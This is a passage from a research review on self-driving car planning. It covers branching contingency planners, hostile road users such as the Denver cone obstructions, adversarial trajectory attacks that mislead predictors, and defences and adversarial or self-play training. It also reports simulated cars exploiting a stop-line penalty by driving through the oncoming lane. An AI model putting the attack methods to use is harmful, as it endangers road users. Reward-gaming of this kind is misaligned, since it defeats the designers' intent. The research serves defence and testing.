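| Branching, without belief updates | 85.6 m | 1.9 m | 7.5 m/s |
| Branching, with belief updates | 91.3 m | 1.6 m | 8.1 m/s |
| Plans for the likeliest mode only | 96.6 m | 1.1 m | 8.5 m/s |

Only the last planner collided. Its reported collision rates, 3.9% and 3.5%, are not whole numbers of runs out of 100, so they may be based on something other than runs. In a third scene, a motorway overtake, the single plan never completed the manoeuvre because no trajectory was safe against everything the other driver might do. With branching, however, the car gets closer to others and brakes harder when it does have to yield. At the T-junction, the branching planner's strongest acceleration or braking averaged 2.9 m/s², compared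 with 1.2 m/s² for the single plan.

The team then tried every branching time. Shorter ones made the car faster but raised the risk. At 2.0 s or less, the planner sometimes found no plan within its risk limit and had to take the least risky one available.

A planner might do better to recalculate the branching time as the scene develops. Zheng and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Some planners branch when the predicted trajectories have moved far enough apart, and others when the predicted distributions are distinct enough that an observation would show which prediction is right. Mustafa and colleagues compared one rule of each type with their fixed branching time of 2.4 s and with an "oracle" that was given the drivers' true intentions.

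| Branching time | Distance covered | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 91.7 m | 4.6% |
| Fixed at 2.4 s | 91.3 m | 4.6% |
| When the belief should be nearly certain | 89.9 m | 4.3% |
| While trajectories stay close together | 88.8 m | 4.2% |

The fixed time did almost as well as the oracle, and the adaptive rules were slightly slower and slightly safer. But the researchers had chosen 2.4 s after testing other values in the same kind of scene, with a car travelling at about 7 m/s. In the kerb scene, a car would have to slow to about 10.6 m/s immediately to get 2.4 s of watching time. A fixed time that suits one junction can be too long or too short on the next street, so the result is weak evidence about how well a fixed time would work for a car that has to drive on many streets.

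### Deciding which modes get a branch

Each extra branch takes computing time, but keeping only the most probable modes is risky because an unlikely mode may be the dangerous one. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that groups modes by what they require of the car. For each mode, the planner calculates a *driving corridor*, the set of positions the car could reach at each moment without hitting anybody. If two corridors overlap a lot, the planner replaces them with their overlap, so one branch is safe in both modes. For example, two drivers who may each slow down or keep going can lead to several modes that all require the car to stay behind them, and these need only one branch.

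The corridors also determine the latest time at which the plan can branch. In one simulated junction with 12 other road users, the car needed 1.7 s to tell the modes apart but could reach both corridors for only the first 0.9 s. The planner replaced the faster corridor with a more cautious one that left time to wait. Without this change, the car failed to cross safely.

Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated 100 merges with three other vehicles:

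| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest mode only | 87 | 7 | 6 | 36 ms |
| Single plan for four modes | 87 | 13 | 0 | 64 ms |
| Four branches, one per mode | 92 | 7 | 1 | 233 ms |
| Two branches, chosen by an earlier method | 92 | 6 | 2 | 105 ms |
| Two branches, from merged corridors | 96 | 4 | 0 | 64 ms |
| Three branches, from merged corridors | 96 | 4 | 0 | 99 ms |

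The reduction in planning time is the best-supported result. Planning with two well-chosen branches took about a quarter as long as planning with four, with no sign of worse driving. The safety differences were one or two runs in 100, and the simulated drivers all followed an ordinary car-following model.

The merging step preserves every predicted mode. In the tests, however, if more than two or three corridors remained after merging, the planner kept the most probable ones and dropped the rest, so a pedestrian's dash would probably be among the first dropped.

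### Many road users and missing branches

The number of possible futures multiplies with each additional road user. Three possible intentions for each of five road users make 243 combinations, and six for each of 12 make more than two billion. Mustafa and colleagues' computing time rose only from 135 ms with one other road user to 204 ms with three, but a busy crossing may have dozens of road users. Zheng and colleagues report that newer solvers, which split the tree into parts and work on them in parallel, plan in tens of milliseconds in dense traffic. This makes larger trees practical, but planners still have to prune them, which can remove a future the car needed to plan for.

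The branching time also becomes harder to set, because the car learns what different people will do at different moments. A driver's turn may be obvious within a second while a pedestrian remains undecided. With a single branching time, the planner has to keep the shared first part of the plan safe for every possibility until the last uncertainty is resolved. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) uses several branching times instead, so that the plan splits each time the car resolves one uncertainty.

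The planner has no branch for a mode that the predictor leaves out, and Zheng and colleagues stress that the safety guarantee covers only the futures in the tree. They describe a 2024 system that checks for scenes unlike its training data and then queries a large language model about how to respond, while the planner keeps fallback trajectories available during the delay. Such systems may catch hazards that nobody listed, but the evidence for them comes from tests, not proofs.

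A predictor that includes running may still miss a dangerous run that starts later. Suppose its modes for a pedestrian 40 m ahead are "waits", "walks now" and "runs now". "Runs now" looks harmless because a pedestrian running at 3 m/s clears the car's path after 1.7 s, and the car arrives after 3.3 s. Each time the car replans, an immediate run still looks harmless until the car is about 20 m away, when it has almost no room left to stop. In the first section's collision, the pedestrian stands still for 2.1 s and starts running when the car is 15 m away.

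Engineers could add a "waits, then runs" mode, but for the first 2.1 s this pedestrian looks exactly like one who keeps waiting, and at 12 m/s the car has to choose a branch by 1.8 s. The part of the plan before the branches split would therefore have to slow the car for everybody who stands at a kerb. If the planner weights the new branch by its tiny probability or allows a small risk, the car will keep its speed, and the designers still have to choose how much a rare collision should count.

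## Hostile drivers and predictors that can be misled

Pedestrians rarely wait and then run, and designers can at least try to estimate how often it happens. Hostile road users, however, choose when to act, and their behaviour takes three forms. *Exploitation* means stepping out or cutting in because the car will stop. *Obstruction* means blocking or vandalising the car. *Deception* means moving in a way that makes the car's predictor forecast incorrectly.

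### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse who yields when a pedestrian meets a self-driving car at a crosswalk. The payoff table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Either side loses 1 point for the delay if it gives way, and in a collision the pedestrian loses 100 points and the driver loses 20. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first.

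| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | −100, −20 | 0, −1 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Which one they reach depends on what they expect. If q is the chance that the car fails to yield, stepping out is worth −100q to the pedestrian and waiting is worth −1, so the pedestrian steps out only if q is below 1%.

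If 2% of human drivers are too distracted or drunk to stop, stepping out is worth −2 at best, and the pedestrian waits even if every other driver would brake. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an article about the same work, Millard-Ball gives this risk as the reason pedestrians usually let cars go first even when they have the right of way. A driverless car is never drunk, and its makers have programmed it to stop. With q close to zero, the pedestrian steps out every time and the car loses 1 every time. To restore the equilibrium in which pedestrians wait, the car would have to hit more than one in a hundred of the people who step out, which no manufacturer could defend.

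The car's stopping distance still gives it some protection. Millard-Ball's argument assumes that the car has room to brake, but a car travelling at 12 m/s needs 18 m to stop, so anyone who steps into its path closer than that risks being hit.

The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, citing Millard-Ball's paper, notes that people must also be able to recognise a driverless car. If they can't, q is an average over all the cars on the street, and with the numbers above, stepping out is worthwhile only if more than half of them are driverless. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors, so pedestrians can single them out even when there are few of them.

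The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Soni and Fox's small experiment with a very slow vehicle. The operator had a cut-off switch, which in effect lowered the volunteers' estimate of q.

Nobody has shown that pedestrians exploit robotaxis on a large scale. Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan gridlocked in 2050, when nearly all cars are driverless, and suggests that cities could respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or by giving more streets to pedestrians. The press reports of 2026 are mostly about vandalism and obstruction. That is weak evidence against widespread exploitation, because newspapers would not report a car stopping for someone who stepped off a kerb.

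Drivers can do the same by cutting in. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and keeps the 23.9 m minimum gap under RSS from the earlier example. A 5 m vehicle that moves into the middle of this gap leaves about 9.5 m in front of the car. The car then has to drop back 14.5 m, which delays it by only 0.7 s. The greater danger is that the other driver brakes hard before the car has restored the gap, because the car may then be unable to stop in time.

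A contingency planner is slightly harder to exploit if it holds the car's speed until the last moment when the car can still stop. A hesitant pedestrian may then wait, because the car hasn't yet shown that it will yield. But people who regularly use the same crossing would soon learn that the car always stops.

### Boxed in by traffic cones

Since Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, one man has harassed its cars about 30 times. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, which stops. He then puts out traffic cones, which the software treats as marking a closed area, and throws eggs. *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) reports that the Corolla is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. This suggests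 a motive but doesn't prove one.

Better prediction would not have helped in Denver, because the car could already forecast that the Corolla and the cones would stay where they were. It was stuck because, as the man knew, every way out involved breaking a rule or hitting something.

Many of the planners in earlier sections treat a complete stop as the safe fallback, but stopping for an obstruction may leave a passenger next to an attacker. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one passenger was helpless and in grave danger while people vandalised a Waymo. A planner that measures danger only by collision risk would classify that passenger as safe. A human driver in the same position might reverse, mount the kerb or push slowly through the cones. Designers could allow the car to do some of this, perhaps with a remote operator's approval, but each exception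 reduces the caution that protects everyone else.

### Movements that mislead the predictor

A predictor forecasts a vehicle's movement partly from its last few seconds, so a hostile driver controls some of the predictor's input. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured the possible effect in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. In 100 scenes from each of three datasets, they used software to search for the change of at most 1 m to one vehicle's recent path that made the forecast most wrong. Averaged over three predictors, the mean error along the forecast path (ADE) rose by 167% and the error at its endpoint (FDE) by 150%. In 62% of cases, the forecast shifted by an average of more than 1.85 m, or half a lane.

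In one scene, a vehicle drove straight beside the car, but the predictor forecast that it would move into the car's lane. The planning rules of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, would then have called for braking at 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Braking like that for no visible reason on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash without involving the hostile driver's vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced an attack on the complete Apollo 6.0 software in a simulator.

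In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that between 9% and 14% of the altered paths from this method required turns that no vehicle could make. When they corrected this method's physical limits, it raised one predictor's ADE from 1.83 m to only 1.88 m. Their own method allows only steering and acceleration that a real vehicle can manage, and it raised the same error to 3.39 m. Across all the predictors they tested, it increased error by more than 50% on general scores and by 37% on scores that give more weight to errors that would change the car's plan. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the altered paths and, on average, judged only about two of them to break traffic rules.

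Both studies assume a very well-informed attacker. Cao and colleagues' attacker has all of the predictor's internal parameters and knows how everyone in the scene will move. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker with full access and one who can only submit inputs and see the forecasts, and the two did about equally well. Robotaxi companies give outsiders neither kind of access. An attacker could build a substitute predictor and hope that a path that misleads it also misleads the real one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 90% of paths made for one predictor also increased another's error, but the error was only 16% to 65% as large as on the original.

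The attacker also has to keep misleading the predictor, because the car can correct for a single bad forecast when it next plans. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on one dataset, altering the attacker's path to distort one forecast raised average displacement error (ADE) by 239%. When one path had to distort every forecast for 3 s, ADE rose by 142%, and the share of shifts larger than half a lane fell from 54% to 22%.

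Cao and colleagues connected a predictor to two planners and counted how often the car crashed or left the road in 150 scenes. In one version the car followed a single 6-second plan, and in the other it replanned every half second. One of the planners was rule-based and always kept to the middle of its lane, so the attack couldn't push the car off the road.

| Planner | Outcome | Single 6 s plan | New plan every 0.5 s |
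|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Collisions | 26 | 12 |
| Optimises its path | Collisions | 10 | 7 |
| Optimises its path | Left the road | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved the harm in two of the three rows, but the attack still worked in a fair number of scenes. These figures probably overstate the danger because the surrounding vehicles replayed recorded tracks and could not brake in response when the car stopped suddenly in front of them. The paper also gives no collision count for the same scenes without an attack.

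Fooling a predictor does not necessarily cause a crash. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars and drones, that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the whole vehicle. Under their rules, a sensor attack leads to a false forecast only if it reliably produces errors in every frame.

For now, this threat looks less urgent than obstruction, because someone who wants to stop a robotaxi can park in front of it without knowing its software or driving with centimetre accuracy. Deception would become more attractive if a company's predictor leaked. The results also matter for erratic drivers, since a small share of normal trajectories look just like the altered ones, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a predictor could make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

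### What the defences cost

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the altered paths change acceleration unusually often, and based several defences on this. *Data augmentation* adds randomly altered paths to the training data so that the network learns to cope with them. *Trajectory smoothing* evens out the observed path before the network sees it. Using both in training cut the prediction error under attack by 26% but raised it by 11% in normal traffic. Smoothing every path only while driving cut the error under attack by just 13% and raised it by 28% in normal traffic, because the network had not trained on smoothed paths.

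In *adversarial training*, engineers generate misleading paths for the current network, then train it on those paths to forecast what the vehicle really did next. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, compares this method with the other defences. Their version also trains the network to recognise whether a vehicle is going straight, left or right, and how closely it follows the one in front. The table shows average errors on one of their three datasets.

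| Defence | Error under attack | Error in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 m | 1.43 m |
| Random changes to the training data | 4.62 m | 1.54 m |
| Smoothing in training and in use | 4.67 m | 1.50 m |
| Smoothing in use only | 4.32 m | 1.68 m |
| Adversarial training | 3.79 m | 1.67 m |
| Jiao and colleagues' version | 3.51 m | 1.75 m |

Every defence makes ordinary forecasts worse, and even with the strongest one, the error under attack is about two and a half times the undefended predictor's normal error. Adversarial training also protects best against the kinds of attack used in training. For attacks that push the forecast forwards, standard adversarial training on the same kind of attack cut the error from 3.59 m to 1.64 m, while training on sideways attacks cut it only to 3.01 m.

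The same defence seems to involve an even worse trade-off in Cao and colleagues' results. It lowered the miss rate under attack from 44.0% to 36.4% but raised the miss rate without an attack from 28.2% to 35.1%. On these figures, the defended predictor would miss less often overall only if nearly half of the vehicles around the car were attacking it.

*Anomaly detection* is meant to avoid this drawback by treating only suspicious vehicles differently. Zhang and colleagues' best detector, which flags a path when its acceleration varies too much, caught 88% of altered paths and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. If one vehicle in 100,000 were hostile, it would produce about 31,000 false alarms for every attacker it caught. An alarm only led to smoothing that vehicle's path, so the false alarms did limited damage, and the error on normal paths rose by 6%. The error under attack fell by just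 12%.

*Randomised smoothing* gives the predictor several slightly different versions of the observed path and averages its forecasts:

g(x) = (1/N) · Σ f(x + εᵢ)

Here x is the observed path, f is the predictor, and each εᵢ is a fresh draw of random noise. A misleading path must be precise to work, and the noise disrupts it. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method with N = 20 on two predictors in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026). They added noise either to the positions or to the vehicle's controls, such as acceleration. Adding it to the controls keeps the noisy paths physically possible. For each predictor, the table shows the setting that reduced the error under attack in every test without retraining. The left turns come from a driving simulator, and the roundabouts come from recordings of German traffic.

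| Predictor | Scenes | Normal error, without → with smoothing | Error under a 1 m attack, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Left turns | 0.47 → 0.47 m | 2.06 → 2.02 m |
| Trajectron++ | Roundabouts | 0.12 → 0.34 m | 6.34 → 2.71 m |
| ADAPT | Left turns | 1.17 → 1.16 m | 2.95 → 1.43 m |
| ADAPT | Roundabouts | 0.54 → 0.49 m | 0.75 → 0.57 m |

In three of the four rows, the defence didn't increase error in normal traffic, so it sacrifices the least normal accuracy of these methods. But the gains range from 2% to 57%, and the right kind of noise depends on the predictor. Adding the largest amount of position noise to ADAPT increased its normal error on roundabouts from 0.54 m to 3.54 m. If the noise changes the prediction from "waits" to "crosses" in some of the 20 runs, averaging them may also bring back the predicted pedestrian who stops halfway into the lane. The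 study tested only forecasts, without a planner or a moving car, and it doesn't describe an attacker who knows about the smoothing and plans around it.

### An opponent who adapts

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways of cutting in, and the car crashes in ten of them. Write p(i) for how often drivers use manoeuvre i, and h(i) for the harm it causes. For drivers who mean no harm, the expected harm is

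Σ p(i) · h(i)

which here is a crash in 1% of cut-ins. An attacker who knows the car's weaknesses can instead cause

max over i of h(i)

which is a crash every time. If engineers fix nine of the ten weak points, the rate among ordinary drivers falls to 0.1%, while the attacker switches to the tenth and still succeeds every time. Developers may find the tenth first by using simulated adversaries, but they can't know that they have found the last one.

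This is why a good average record does not limit the harm from hostility. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that Waymo's fleet has driven over 270 million driverless miles and adds 4 million each week. At that pace the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles while the man in Denver was active, so his 30 incidents amount to less than one per million miles. That rate is low, but it depends on how many people choose to do this, and ten imitators could raise it tenfold within a week. Pedestrians who run out from the kerb don't coordinate, but people can learn from a video how to trick a robotaxi.

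An opponent can also adapt to β by behaving well until the car has committed to a maneuver. Reachable sets are harder to defeat, but they produce a car that yields to almost everyone, which gives other drivers a reason to exploit it. Defending against deception has a similar drawback, because if the car brakes whenever a forecast seems unreliable, a driver can make it brake by acting suspiciously.

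A physical attacker risks injury and is filmed by the car's cameras. These are strong deterrents when the attacker has to be part of the crash, and they probably explain why few people jump in front of moving cars. But the risk of injury is small for someone who blocks a car that is sure to stop, or for a driver who stays in the next lane while the car brakes because of a false prediction and is hit from behind.

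Filming deters people only if the footage shows something the authorities will punish. A misleading path looks like ordinary driving, so a recording of it might prove nothing. Police in Denver had the man's description and his car's registration, but he still went on to about 30 incidents. The district attorney's office told the *Denver Post* that it did not believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage, although Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000. According to Tangermann, the office has since started collecting evidence of possible damage and is working with the city's lawyers on a legal way to stop him.

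## Training and testing against simulated adversaries

Developers would rather find a car's weak points in simulation than on public roads, but ordinary simulated traffic seldom exposes them. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators control the other vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded tracks. Engineers therefore add a simulated adversary, a road user whose movements an algorithm chooses to cause trouble for the car. They use adversaries both to test a finished planner and to train a better one.

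### Generating a dangerous scene

An algorithm that looked only for collisions would find useless ones, such as a driver who crosses three lanes to ram the car. Scene generators therefore weigh danger against realism:

score(y) = danger(y, plan) + λ · ln p(y | s)

Here y is the adversary's trajectory, p(y | s) is its probability in scene s according to a model of ordinary traffic, and λ is the weight given to realism.

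*Gradient search* starts with an ordinary trajectory and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that raises the score fastest. The search has to start again for every scene. A *learned adversary* is a network trained on many scenes to produce harmful movements directly. *Guided diffusion* pushes a diffusion model's trajectories towards a conflict while the model removes the noise, as Zhao and Soatto's planner does during driving.

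*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a learned adversary called ADV-0. Ideally, it would choose each trajectory with the probability

p_adv(y | s) = p(y | s) · exp(−J(y) / τ) / Z

J(y) is the total reward the planner earns if the adversary follows y, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the *temperature* τ sets how aggressive the adversary is. Suppose a driver in the next lane has three possible futures:

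| What the driver does | Planner's reward | Ordinary traffic | τ = 10 | τ = 2 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 10 | 98% | 97.4% | 83% | 4% |
| Moves over with room to spare | 8 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 4% | 1% |
| Cuts in sharply | 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 95% |

The adversary behaves almost like ordinary traffic at τ = 10 and nearly always cuts in at τ = 1. In ADV-0's experiments, a middle setting produced the best planners. The most aggressive setting gave worse results, probably because the adversary overwhelmed the planner before it had learned much. Like Zhao and Soatto's steering, this method never produces a movement to which the traffic model gives zero probability.

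The next table shows how often several generators caused each of three cars to crash. The first car replays its recorded path whatever happens, the second follows simple rules for keeping its distance, and the third uses a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

| Source of the other vehicle's movement | Car on a fixed track | Rule-following car | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, no adversary | – | 19% | 17% |
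| KING (gradient search) | 23% | 24% | 21% |
| CAT (picks the likeliest collision from a predictor's forecasts) | 90% | 43% | 37% |
| ADV-0 | 91% | 46% | 41% |
| Hand-designed attack | 100% | 75% | 70% |

CAT and ADV-0 succeeded about half as often when the car could react, so tests against a car on a fixed path overstate how dangerous a scene is. The hand-designed attack caused the most crashes.

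Gradient search was the weakest attack in this table, but in *World Models as Adversaries* an aggressive version modelled on KING disrupted the planner more than the paper's own adversary did, though with less realistic movements. The result evidently depends on how aggressive each team makes the search.

Another comparison measured the share of the time that the adversary broke limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). It was 36% for STRIVE, which searches with the help of a learned traffic model, 13% for SafeSim, which uses guided diffusion, and 0.04% for CARS, a diffusion model further trained by reinforcement learning. The team that ran the comparison also developed CARS, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

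### Training as a contest

Adversarial training, which the previous section applied to predictors, works for planners too. The planner practises against the adversary, and the adversary adapts to the improved planner. Written as a *min-max* problem, the aim is

max over θ of min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)

where θ stands for the planner's parameters, ψ for the adversary's, and J for the planner's average reward. The adversary lowers J, within limits that keep it realistic, and the planner raises it again.

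ADV-0 uses scenes from Waymo recordings. In each scene, a traffic model proposes several trajectories for one background vehicle. The software estimates the planner's reward under each trajectory by comparing it with the planner's recent drives in the same scene. It then picks one trajectory using the temperature rule, and the planner trains against it. The software also pairs the proposed trajectories and trains the traffic model to favour the more harmful one in each pair, with a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary traffic.

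Comparing against old drives saves a great deal of simulation, and it ranked four out of five pairs of attacks the same way as a full simulation did. The attacks it chose were slightly too mild. They left the planner with an average reward of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the attacks a full simulation would have chosen.

ADV-0 counts any loss of reward as a success for the adversary, so it also finds ways to make the car stall at a junction without crashing. A stall like this is closer to what happened in Denver than a staged collision is.

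The table shows how often planners crashed after different kinds of training, averaged over six reinforcement-learning methods.

| Trained against | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% |
| Hand-designed attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% |
| CAT attacks | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% |

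The last column is the fairest test because none of these planners had trained on attacks from SAGE, a different generator. Training with ADV-0 cut crashes under those attacks by over a fifth. In ordinary recorded traffic, it also cut crashes by about a quarter and raised the share of the route completed from 69% to 74%.

But a planner that crashes in 16% of ordinary scenes drives very poorly, even though some of those crashes happen because the recorded vehicles can't brake for the car. A planner this weak would probably benefit a lot from any extra practice, while the same practice could worsen one that already drives well.

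The team also used ADV-0 to fine-tune two planners that had learned by imitating people. Crash rates fell from 36% to 26% for one and from 40% to 31% for the other. Both completed more of their routes, though the paper's detailed trajectory analysis shows some loss of efficiency.

### The price in ordinary driving

*World Models as Adversaries* starts with a much better planner, Plan-R1, which chooses the car's motion tokens while a companion network predicts everyone else's. The paper turns the companion network into the adversary by giving it a role label. The network then moves most vehicles normally and makes one or two attack.

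When two vehicles attack together, the software has to work out how much each contributed. It switches one of them back to its normal role, reruns the scene and compares the planner's scores:

contribution of vehicle i = U(attack without i) − U(full attack)

Here U is the planner's score. If the planner scores 0.4 under the full attack and 0.7 when the second vehicle behaves normally, that vehicle contributed 0.3. The adversary also gets credit for what the pair achieves jointly, because two vehicles may box the car in when neither could alone.

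The team then froze the adversary and fine-tuned the planner against it, penalizing it for driving worse than the original planner in normal traffic. The table gives scores out of 100, including those of PDM-Closed, a planner that follows hand-written rules. The InterPlan benchmark adds difficult, hand-made situations to nuPlan scenes.

| Test | Plan-R1 | After adversarial training | PDM-Closed |
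|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, hard scenes, others don't react | 77.5 | 80.1 | 65.1 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, others react | 90.0 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| InterPlan, all scenes | 56.6 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
| InterPlan, rare scenes | 34.9 | 40.7 | 45.9 |

Adversarial training helped most in the rare scenes it is meant for, but the rule-based planner still scores higher in three of the four rows.

In a separate test on the hard scenes, where a learned model drove the other vehicles normally, the training raised the planner's collision score from 89.2 to 93.4 but lowered its progress score from 87.9 to 83.6 and its comfort score from 99.3 to 95.2. The fine-tuned planner is safer partly because it gives way more. Without the penalties that protect normal driving, it would have scored 0.2 points higher on the hard scenes and 2.1 points lower on random scenes.

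Training both networks at the same time, which is closer to the min-max formula, gave worse results, took 2.35 times as much computing, and failed in one run out of three. A drawback of the team's more stable method is that the adversary never searches for weaknesses the planner acquired during fine-tuning.

### Self-play

A planner can also learn to deal with other people without a designated adversary. In *self-play*, copies of one driving policy share the road and learn from their interactions. According to *TerraZero* (2026), this is attractive because the traffic improves along with the policy, so the interactions get harder without anyone designing them.

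The largest published example comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues describe Gigaflow, a simulator in which up to 150 road users share each simulated world and one network controls them all. The network has only six million parameters. Each road user has its own destination, its own size and its own random weights in the reward:

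R = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ

The terms rᵢ cover goals such as reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. A driver with a low weight on red lights will often run them, and a few drivers will go against the traffic. Each copy of the network sees only its own reward weights. The network also keeps no memory from one step to the next, so it cannot build up a belief about a particular driver as the planners in earlier sections do. It has to learn actions that work well across a range of driving styles.

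One training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted rate of under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000.

The policy trained without any human driving data. It was then tested on three benchmarks it had not trained on (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax), and on each it beat the previous best planner, which specialists had built or trained for that benchmark. The policy collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to drive among road users unlike those it trained with.

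Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of the 187 collisions in Waymax to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest involved scenes that began with a collision or simulated drivers that swerved into the car. In CARLA, a fifth of all faults came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the car. The team treats these as a limitation of the benchmark and argues that a policy could prevent them only by drastically overfitting to that kind of scene. But the policy might have avoided some of these collisions by slowing down earlier, as in the kerb scene.

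Gigaflow's policy went 3 million km between incidents in a simulation where every road user was a copy of that policy with its weights set for safety. The result shows how well careful copies interact, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would do around drunk drivers.

### Partners who know each other too well

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, had already shown how self-taught partners can mislead their designers. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, and learned to do so by favouring particular landmarks. In successful runs, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of cases, and the other two shared the remaining landmarks in a similarly lopsided way.

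The researchers then replaced two of the agents with strangers that each always went to a fixed landmark, leaving agent 3 to take the free one. The group covered all three landmarks in 78% of runs when the free one was agent 3's favourite, but in only 5% or 2% when it was one of the others. Agent 3 had learned where its partners usually went instead of learning to look for the free landmark.

Shuffling the agents' order in every run removed most of this gap, because no agent could rely on a particular partner's habits. Training several versions of each agent improved their results with each other but not with unfamiliar agents. Matiisen and colleagues applied this lesson to self-driving cars, writing that a car changing lanes must cope with other drivers "however hostile or incompetent they are".

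The same weakness appears in newer work on driving. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play and tested them with different kinds of traffic. The policies almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves, but they caused collisions about ten times as often among drivers that followed a simple rule-based model. Training for 100 billion steps did not close the gap. The rule-based drivers behaved conventionally, keeping to their lanes and maintaining a distance from the vehicle ahead.

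Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's random driving styles an effective but resource-intensive remedy. They also tried a less demanding one, a combined planner that follows a rule-based planner and switches to the self-taught policy only when none of the rule-based options is acceptable. In interactive scenes with rule-based traffic, the combined planner scored 57, compared with 45 for the self-taught policy alone and 24 for the rule-based planner. But against deliberately cautious drivers, it did no better than the self-taught policy.

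Training with varied partners does not guarantee sensible driving either. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth of the size. Their two networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. One of them, a transformer, collided about as rarely as Gigaflow, but it broke rules and got stuck. Sometimes it pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming vehicle, and both stopped permanently.

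Some simulated cars also learned to run red lights without being penalised. The simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so these cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. The team found this in 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.

A self-taught policy may also learn conventions that people don't share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues call these conventions "alien" in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), and counter them by adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for staying close to a large model of human driving. Both methods make the policy easier for people to predict, but they also make the simulated traffic more normal, which may narrow the range of behaviour the policy is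 trained on.

It's still unclear how much self-play improves on simpler training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car among replayed and rule-following vehicles, and found no consistent advantage.

### Which simulated crashes are worth having

Suppose a generator makes a driver swerve into the car from half a metre away. No driver could avoid the crash, so it reveals nothing about the planner. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore count a crash against the tested system only if

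the system crashes, and a reference driver in its place does not

The CARS generator keeps the adversary's movement fixed and replays the scene with a reference driver in the car's position. The main reference driver is a braking model used with UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and compares the car with a "careful and competent" driver. A Japanese model of the same kind and RSS served as checks on the results.

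The table shows the share of generated crashes that each reference driver would have avoided. CARS was trained to attack the planner in the first row, then tested against the other planners and on the other roads without further training.

| Test | UN braking model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets (nuScenes), original planner | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| City streets, simpler diffusion planner | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
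| City streets, planner of a different design | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% |
| Chinese motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

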